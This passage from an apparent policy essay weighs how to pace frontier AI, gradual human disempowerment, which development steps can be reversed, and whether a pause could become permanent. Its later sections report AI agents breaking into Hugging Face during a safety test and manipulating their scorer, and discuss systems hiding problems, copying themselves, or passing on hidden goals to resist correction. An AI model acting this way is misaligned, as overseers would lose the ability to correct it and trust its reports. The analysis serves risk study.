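These are the middle values of wide ranges from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the real delays could be very different. The estimate for the longer waiting period generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that applied the waiting period only to major new models would gain less time. The project's model also produced the estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

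If the estimates are roughly right, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would gain much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. To gain that much, governments would have to lengthen the period considerably or add other limits. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day experiment, partly because it lets a company practise. A company that has already worked out which uses of a model count as AI research could extend the wait from two weeks to six months much faster than one that hasn't.

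### Who decides, and who needs permission

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but does not want him designing the rules. He argues that every part of the plan suits Anthropic, which could revise any part that got in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which followed in November.

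Karpf's sharpest criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are severe. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors did, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, they would soon apply for jobs at the company. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

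Amodei's second essay answers part of this. He wants a law that requires every leading company to admit evaluators and lets the government block the training or release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk. That would give the evaluators' findings some force. It would not settle who pays the evaluators, and companies would still have great influence over the law if legislators started from a draft by one of them.

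David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, thinks companies that want to slow down should simply do it. He believes they need no permission from Washington (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*), and he told them to ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather make companies liable for harm their products cause than have officials approve each model.

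Nothing stops a company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic's 14-day wait shows. Slowing down together is legally riskier. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a lawsuit that included both statements, filed within about a week by four consumers against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree to compete less usually gain at their customers' expense. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid the need for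 a private agreement.

Liability also works badly for the largest harms. A company can pay at most what it is worth, and after an irreversible takeover there would be no court to make it pay. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on this claim. The company builds some of the most capable systems in the world so that competitors will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. If even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does little to make up for the extra speed. Amodei also concedes that the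 strategy works, though less well, for a company not in the lead.

In defence of Anthropic's approach, Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practices. This is some evidence that good practices spread, but not that they would be enough for a system that could defeat its makers.

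Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow down to about 50, but thought the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

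A driver in fog can safely keep moving if the car can stop within the distance the driver can see. Stopping AI development would require time to recognise a danger, agree on what to do and check that others had stopped too. Anthropic noted in June that the inspection systems behind earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and that there is less time now.

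## The case that lock-in builds up gradually

The positions so far all assume a moment of decision, when somebody launches a superintelligence, holds it back or slows its development. Other writers doubt that such a moment will come. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to read its X-rays. The system works well, so when two radiologists retire, the hospital does not replace them, and medical students who hear about this choose other specialties. Fifteen years later the hospital cannot manage without the system, though nobody decided to make it permanent.

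### Small choices that add up

A market can settle on one technology without anyone choosing that outcome. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) studied two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. People arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each picks whichever is worth more to them when they arrive.

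Suppose people choose between technologies A and B. Each person values the one they prefer at 10 and the other at 5, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. The first people to arrive take what they prefer. Once A is three adopters ahead, its lead adds 6 to its value, more than the 5 by which some people prefer B, so everyone after that chooses A. If the first three arrivals all prefer A, a one-in-eight chance, A is locked in from then on. On average, it takes nine arrivals for one technology to be locked in.

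Switching gets more expensive as A's lead grows. When A is 3 ahead, a newcomer who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 1 to choose B. The subsidy has to be more than 15 when A is 10 ahead, and more than 195 when A is 100 ahead.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose each adopter of B adds 3 to its value instead of 2. If the first three arrivals prefer A, everyone after them still chooses A. Once 100 people have adopted A, it is worth 210 to a newcomer who prefers it. B would have been worth 305 to the same newcomer if those 100 people had adopted B instead.

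*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers switched to petrol.

AI seems to have increasing returns when it competes with human labour. Each firm that hands work to AI gives developers more money and experience to improve it, and gives young people less reason to learn the work themselves. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as it spreads, because engineers run out of good dam sites, so other sources of power keep a share of the market. Some economists think lasting mistakes are rare, since anyone who spots a better technology can profit by organising the switch.

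Arthur's simplest example is an island where drivers choose which side of the road to use. Once nearly all of them keep left, no driver can safely switch alone. But a government can switch everyone at once, as Sweden's did in 1967. Lock-in among individuals is much less worrying if some institution can still organise a reversal.

### Too early to know, too late to change

That institution would have to know what to change before change became too expensive. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that this knowledge usually comes too late. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much of the economy depends on it that changing it is expensive and slow. He gave the example of a British Royal Commission in the early days of the motor car,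 which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

In the worked example, the value of building depends on the chance of correcting a bad outcome when the harm is discovered. A developer who puts that chance at 95 per cent would build at once, since building is then worth 74 and waiting for full information is worth 72. But if the harm takes ten years to discover, and growing dependence has cut the chance to 70 per cent by then, building was worth only 65.

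Waiting is worth much less than 72 if a technology's effects on society appear only once millions of people use it, because a pause before release will reveal few of them. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could still change easily after discovering a mistake, rather than rely on better forecasts.

### How people could become unnecessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and voters, the obvious candidates for organising a way back from dependence on AI, may lose the ability to do so. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can function without human work and thought. People easily overlook the second reason because nobody has ever seen a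 society that didn't depend on human work and thought.

In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies serve ordinary people because they have money to spend, and most of them have it because someone needs their work. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Wages would fall, and ordinary people would have less influence over what the economy produces. They might still live comfortably on investments or state payments. In a worse case, businesses run by AI would outbid them for land and energy.

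Wages might not provide a warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI can do everything.

Governments also need people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live off oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily than states that have to tax them, and a government that lived off taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It would also need fewer people to carry out its orders, and an automated army might not refuse orders as human soldiers sometimes have. In August 1991, for example, a hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

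Culture depends on people to pass on ideas, so an idea that ruins the community that believes in it tends to disappear with that community. This limits how harmful a successful idea can be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, they could keep such an idea in circulation even if its human followers fared badly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check. If people lost their wages, for example, voters could demand that the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money just when it needed them less, because it would no longer rely on their taxes. If they won more direct control over the state, its policies would follow public opinion more closely, but by then AI might be shaping public opinion.

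Companies that gain from replacing people could also make things worse by using their profits to sway governments and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. All of this can happen if each firm, government or customer just responds sensibly to competition, even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

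### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and land, and AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. He expects this to make a small group of people extremely powerful rather than leave everyone powerless. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China or the heads of AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a future in which researchers solve alignment but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

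Kulveit answered online that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II fled the country. The objection is fair, and it makes the monarchy's history look more like a series of takeovers than a slow decline.

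Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks people with money will decide what AI produces, because they will choose what to read and watch. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change what buyers choose.

For most people, it may not matter much which of them is right about who ends up in charge. Even if a few hundred owners kept control, the other eight billion people would have lost the means to correct the outcome.

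Davidson's objection that matters most for timing is that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. This is a good reason not to settle every detail today. But it assumes that the harm becomes visible while people still have the power to respond. Collingridge doubted this, and the model of rising wages makes it less likely. How much a loss matters also depends on what people have to fall back on, since a worker who loses their savings can earn more but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing.

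Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. Some firms still sell honest systems, but most people dismiss the warnings as an attack on their way of life. Those who refuse to rely on such AI own a shrinking share of the economy.

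Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the future could branch or reverse rather than steadily worsen. The 2026 campaigns for a slowdown or a ban support his argument. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it, because those who refuse to replace people would lose out to those who replace them. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that decline is inevitable, but he does not show that resistance would come early enough or be aimed at the right thing.

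### Before anyone sees a takeover

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, which he defines as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. He thinks it could come years before AI visibly controls anything.

He gives three examples. A company might have a superhuman system that it has not yet released and does not know how to align, while others are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. Or many weak, specialised systems might be spreading through the economy and making so much money that political opposition to any slowdown is too strong to overcome. Or AI might be good at little except persuasion, but have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risks seriously.

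Only the first example involves a very capable system. Many proposals for pacing rely on safety tests of individual models, but these tests would miss the other two examples because the danger there comes from politics and public debate rather than from what any one model can do.

Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. One critic objected that gradual loss is the reality and a single date is at best an approximation to it. A date is still useful to someone deciding whether a ten-year research project will finish in time, but less so to a government, which could spend years looking for the decisive day while its options disappeared one by one.

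### Whether a bad outcome could last

Losing influence is irreversible only if people cannot win it back. In the past, they have had chances to do so when rulers died, soldiers mutinied or new inventions upset the existing order. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that this pattern could end with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It concludes that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly, and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions or even trillions of years.

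Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how a government that dominated the world might do this. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, then give the AGI authority over the police and the armed forces. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places in case an accident destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way.

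These institutions would need AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Solving alignment would therefore make this kind of lock-in easier, and a pause that ended as soon as researchers solved alignment would not remove the danger.

A government would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the periods kept doubling in length and the government had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have less than an even chance of lasting seven periods, or 1,270 years, and would eventually fall. If the risk instead started at 10 per cent and halved every period, the government would have about an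 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

No regime in history has managed anything like the second case, which is the main reason to doubt that a future one would. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison works only if the sources of disruption are running out, and he thinks they may be. Rulers could live indefinitely or copy themselves, a single world power would have no foreign rivals, and inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent.

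Each of these is uncertain. The regime would first have to survive its early years, while its leaders still depended on people who could turn against them. Its founders could not foresee every situation, so the AGI would have to interpret their instructions, and copies with different experiences might disagree. A ruler who lived for centuries might also change their mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such lock-in is feasible, not that it will happen.

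But an outcome can be locked in even if no regime lasts. They define a feature of society as locked in once events have ruled out most of the ways it might have turned out in the long run. The first countries to settle space might change their governments many times and still keep what they had claimed. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through changes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

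### Repeated review and limits on dependence

If lock-in builds up gradually, a single decision to go ahead or stop settles much less than people who hold the other positions assume. During a pause in training, people would still find new uses for existing models, so dependence on them could keep growing. And a regulator could correctly judge a new model to be safe without deciding how much authority companies and ministries should give it.

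People who hold this view would want governments to keep checking how much they can still change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular writing and video comes from people. They also suggest tracking the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them. A government could decide in advance which readings would make it reconsider, while it still had the power to act on them.

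It could also limit dependence directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important industries. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and a country that adopted strict limits alone could fall behind others.

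Some limits on reliance would require less sacrifice. In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching its students to navigate by the stars, partly for fear that an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The Navy did not have to give up satellites to do this. A hospital could likewise let AI read most of its X-rays and still train enough radiologists to take over if the system failed.

That distinction partly answers another of Davidson's objections. He thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If AI diagnosed cancer more accurately than doctors, patients would die under a rule that doctors must make every diagnosis. Requiring only that the hospital be able to change or replace its system would do much less harm and preserve what matters most for reversibility. The hospital should adopt this requirement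 early, because it is much easier to keep a profession going than to rebuild it after the last people who could teach it have retired.

These measures need time to work. If recursive self-improvement produced a system that could defeat its makers within a few months, an annual review of how much a country depended on AI would probably come too late.

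## Which steps in development can be undone

Developers can still undo most of what they do with AI. A company can delete a model it has trained or stop selling access to it. Later steps are harder to reverse, and a few may be irreversible. The table lists seven steps in roughly the order companies take them, although many companies never publish a model's weights. The reversal times are rough judgements because companies rarely report them.

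| Step | What people can undo | Who can do it | How fast | What it costs, or what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Delete the weights | The developer | Minutes | The money spent on training |
| Using it inside the company | Withdraw the model, then check or redo its work | The developer | Hours to withdraw it, months to check its work | More work to redo the longer staff have relied on it |
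| Offering it through a controlled service | Change or withdraw the model | The developer, perhaps on a government's orders | Hours to days | Disruption for customers; the answers it has already given remain |
| Releasing its weights | Remove official downloads and restrict large-scale use | Websites and governments, but only in part | Days to years | Costly policing; private copies remain |
| Using it to do AI research | Stop the research | The developer | Days | A lost lead over rivals; the discoveries remain |
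| Letting it build successors with little human review | Return to the last model that people understood | The developer, if it kept that model and staff can work without the newer ones | Weeks to months | All progress since then |
| Giving a superhuman system wide freedom to act | Perhaps nothing, unless the system cooperates | Possibly nobody | Unknown | Possibly human control itself |

### While only the developer has the model

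Training produces a file of weights. Until somebody else copies that file, the developer can delete it and lose only the cost of training.

Once staff use the model, the developer can still withdraw it quickly, but checking the work it has done may take months. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025, and Claude writes most of it. If Anthropic discovered that one version of Claude had been introducing errors, it could switch that version off immediately. It would then have to find everything that version had written, and everything staff and later versions had built on top of it.

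A developer that offers a model through its own service keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can still change the model for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but started withdrawing the update within days because the new version flattered users excessively. In August it replaced GPT-4o altogether, and so many users protested that it soon restored the model for paying customers. Both changes were technically easy, but the second failed because people had come to depend on GPT-4o.

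Nobody can take back the answers a model has already given. Rivals can collect those answers and train their own models on them, so they can copy some of the model's ability even when its developer controls access to it.

### Copies beyond recall

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people who had already downloaded the weights kept them, and many were soon building their own versions. A company that publishes weights openly is deliberately letting people keep copies and build on them.

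Governments could still make a published model harder to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, builds on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Even at four bits per parameter, a model of that size would fill the memory of more than forty gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, so a government that controlled data centres could prevent most large-scale use. But it could not find every copy, and someone could keep a copy on a disk until hardware gets cheaper.

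Moonshot took the reversible step first when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering the model through its own apps and paid service on 24 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 4 November. It also measured how well the model could write programs that exploit security flaws, and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. If Moonshot had discovered a worse problem in those eleven days, it could have kept the weights to itself. Now that the weights are public, Moonshot cannot stop anyone from training the model further and perhaps restoring the ability it had reduced.

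Published models also limit how long a more secretive company's decisions stay reversible. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best open-weight models on 3 December with the first publicly available closed models to score as well. A closed model had first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the open-weight models, 93 days before that date. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it has grown because no better open-weight model has appeared since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May the research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January at four months.

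A company that withdraws a dangerous model may therefore gain only about three months before people can download something equally capable. The gap could be longer for a particular dangerous skill, especially if developers remove that skill, as Moonshot did. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them more time to anticipate a danger.

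### Know-how that nobody can unlearn

A company can stop using a model for AI research within a few days, but it cannot unlearn what the model discovered. It also cannot keep a discovery secret for long if competitors know that something works. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and did not publish the training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was 130 days behind o1-preview by Raschka's measure, along with a paper describing how to train such a model. If OpenAI had then deleted o1-preview, the method would still have been available to everyone.

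Knowledge is occasionally lost. In the 2000s, American officials who wanted to renew old nuclear warheads found that hardly anyone remembered how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in the warheads, and relearning it took years. But very few people had ever made Fogbank, whereas thousands of people at competing companies know how to train large AI models, and a valuable improvement may fit on a few pages.

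A training recipe is easier to steal than a model's weights. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) think that if an American company soon trained an AI better than its best researchers, China could probably steal the recipe, and maybe the weights as well.

Safety methods are just as hard to unlearn. If researchers found a reliable way to align AI systems during a pause, developers would still have it after the pause ended.

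### Why hidden chips become more dangerous

Better methods also weaken any restriction on computing power. If the amount needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cited, the same chips can do eight times as much after two years. Chips that inspectors miss when a restriction begins become more dangerous every year, even if their owners never get more.

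Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, training runs below 10²² operations need no approval. If methods kept improving at their current rate, then after about four and a half years a run of about 10²² operations could produce a model that now takes 10²⁴, the treaty's upper limit. At typical efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes around eighteen days on about 1,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. A run of 10²² takes the same time on sixteen of these chips, which fit in two servers.

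If the treaty's restrictions on algorithm research failed, inspectors would have to keep lowering the limits until they were searching for equipment that a small business might own.

Hidden projects might not improve this quickly by themselves. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed amount of computing power. He notes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without being held back by a shortage of computing power. He still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later, since researchers need chips for their experiments. Some new methods may also work only in very large training runs. If he is right, a project with a few hidden chips would depend heavily on outside ideas, and the restriction would last longer if governments also stopped those ideas from spreading.

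### Research that moves faster than review

When a model does much of the work of building its successor, people can correct mistakes only if they keep up with checking that work. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. By "leading", Anthropic means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises it.

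Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 changes a day and the agents make 1,500. After 60 days there are 30,000 unchecked changes, and a change made that day waits a month for review. If the agents then double their output, the wait grows to five months after another 60 days. By the time a reviewer finds a serious mistake, the agents may have built several new models on top of it.

The company could slow the agents down or use AI to do the checking. Checking by AI is much cheaper, but its results are only as trustworthy as the AI that does it. If the checker comes from the same family of models as the researcher, both may have the same fault.

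A software fault can survive even careful human review. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson described how to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into something a computer can run. His compiler secretly added a back door to a login program. When someone used it to build a new compiler, it tampered with that one in the same way. A programmer could read every line of the new compiler's code and find nothing wrong.

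Programmers later learned to detect this trick by rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results bit by bit. This check doesn't work for AI models, because separate training runs produce different weights even when nothing is wrong. A developer that suspected its models of passing on a hidden goal might therefore have to return to a model from before the problem began. It would need to know when that was, still have the old model, and have people who could continue the research without the newer ones.

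### How close developers are to these stages

Measurements of how long AI systems can work alone give some idea of how much they might do before anyone checks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If this continued, in about ten months models would reach tasks that take a person a full month of work.

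The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons seems reliable. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people need to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons might be 2.3 times too long or too short, but an error of that size would move the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks by only about four months.

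It is less clear that the tests represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's tests with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure would be about a year and a half behind if it doubled as fast as METR's, but Naam finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October.

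The models are also weaker at judgement. METR asked some of them to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research next requires similar judgement, so people may be needed for longer than the time horizons suggest.

The amount of code AI writes is even weaker evidence. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says Anthropic's figures show a helpful tool, not "a great leap". This is a fair point about code, but Anthropic's later figures on how much research Claude leads are harder to dismiss.

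In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the first milestone soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

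They changed their forecasts mainly because METR had found a speed-up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the speed-up at about twofold, but it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

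The AI Futures Project had used its model to estimate a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The project studies this question full-time, yet its forecast was out of date within three months. Its new forecast could also be wrong in either direction, but a company or government should not count on much notice before AI starts building its successors with little human help.

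### Systems able to resist correction

Ordinary software doesn't resist when an engineer fixes it, but a capable AI system with goals of its own might hide the problem, copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it alone. If a superhuman system with wide freedom to act did this, people might never regain control. An aligned system would let people change their minds, and might help them undo what it had done. Giving a superhuman system this freedom may therefore be irreversible only when something has gone wrong, which is when people most need to reverse it.

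An AI system might be able to avoid correction without force, by manipulating the information people use to notice problems. OpenAI's agents attempted something similar in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal safety test, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. After finding the answers to the test, they kept coordinating and turned to manipulating the system that scored them. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to replace it.

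The companies contained the attack. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. People could therefore still recover after agents of this ability acted outside their instructions. But these agents were mainly trying to get a better score, so the incident is poor evidence about what would happen with agents that were trying to spread, or to stay hidden for months.

OpenAI's slow response is more worrying than the damage. An agent had been free for a week before the company noticed, according to a Reuters report summarised in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI had seen agents break out of their test environments as early as May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

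Cotra and her colleagues had six days for their investigation and an enormous number of messages and files to go through, so they relied on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They do not believe that agent deceived them but cannot confirm this. OpenAI could stop the attack without removing the motives behind it, and Cotra thinks better security alone is a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

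### A test for the next step

Before approving a step, a decision-maker can ask who could still reverse it afterward, and whether those people would know in time and be able and willing to act. If no one meets all these conditions, the decision-maker should treat the step as irreversible.

Knowing in time means people can notice a problem, decide what to do and do it before the damage becomes permanent. Suppose a company takes a week to notice, two days to decide and one day to act. A ten-day response is fast enough for a chatbot that flatters its users, but much too slow for a system that could copy itself onto thousands of other computers over a weekend.

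Once Moonshot published its weights, it could no longer withdraw the model, so the step fails on the first question. That alone does not make publication a mistake. The test measures only whether people could correct an error, not how bad the error would be, and many models are too weak to do permanent damage. The decision-maker still has to weigh the possible losses against the benefits.

Anthropic could stop using Claude for research, which settles the first question. The second is harder. METR had unusually good access to the company and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The reason is legitimate, since know-how is hard to contain once it spreads. Still, the redactions mean governments and the public have to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing most of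 the evidence behind them, and METR itself was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

A company's willingness to reverse a step depends on how much it would lose by doing so. OpenAI gave up very little when it withdrew an update that made its model too flattering. A company that had to return to a model from six months earlier would lose far more, and its managers would have a strong incentive to look for a different explanation of the problem.

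A company would find it easier to return to an earlier model if it had prepared. Before letting a model build its successor with little review, the company could store the last model its staff understood well, name the person with the authority to return to it, and practise doing so. A waiting period between models would give reviewers more time to find a reason to go back. If a rehearsal showed that staff could no longer work without the newest model, the company would learn this while it could still train them.

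Whether a step can be undone changes over time. A company may be able to withdraw its model today, but in three months other people may be running a published model that is just as capable. The decision-maker therefore has to reassess as models improve and spread, even if the company does nothing further.

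## Whether a pause can be ended, or begun later

People may also want to reverse a pause, but those in charge might never let companies resume. Anyone who would rather continue for now has a similar problem, because they are relying on being able to pause later.

### How a pause might become permanent

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He described three ways this could happen. Legislators could ban it outright, as many countries have banned human cloning, or they could keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Germany ordered its seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. It never restarted them, and it closed its last three reactors in April 2023. The third way is that regulators could make the rules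 so strict that hardly anyone could comply. Barnett thinks this is roughly what happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. People most fear a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. If developers had to prove that a new system was not doing this, Barnett doubts they could do so within decades. Bostrom has a similar worry about government-imposed pauses.

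Much therefore depends on the standard for resuming. A government would not need a proof to apply Carlsmith's test of whether another year of delay still does more good than harm. But officials will be blamed if they approve a dangerous system, and hardly anyone will blame them for waiting another year, so they may drift towards the stricter standard whatever the law requires.

Barnett's range of 10 to 50 per cent includes restrictions that last fifteen years and then lapse, and it also accounts for the chance that governments never restrict AI. It is therefore not an estimate of q, the probability of a permanent pause, which had to stay below 0.44 in the worked example for fully informed waiting to be worthwhile.

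Barnett also argues that a long pause would be very hard to enforce. Governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke a ban on advanced AI might gain far more than a tax haven does. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress would bring the price back down. He concludes that a pause could probably last more than a few decades only under something like a global police state, whose effects on people's habits and institutions would outlast the pause.

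This weakens the argument that a pause could be permanent. As critics replied, most governments would sooner give up a pause than live under such a regime. Barnett does not find it particularly plausible that humanity would never build advanced AI. He thinks the greater danger is a generation-long pause that does lasting political damage.

### If the investors leave

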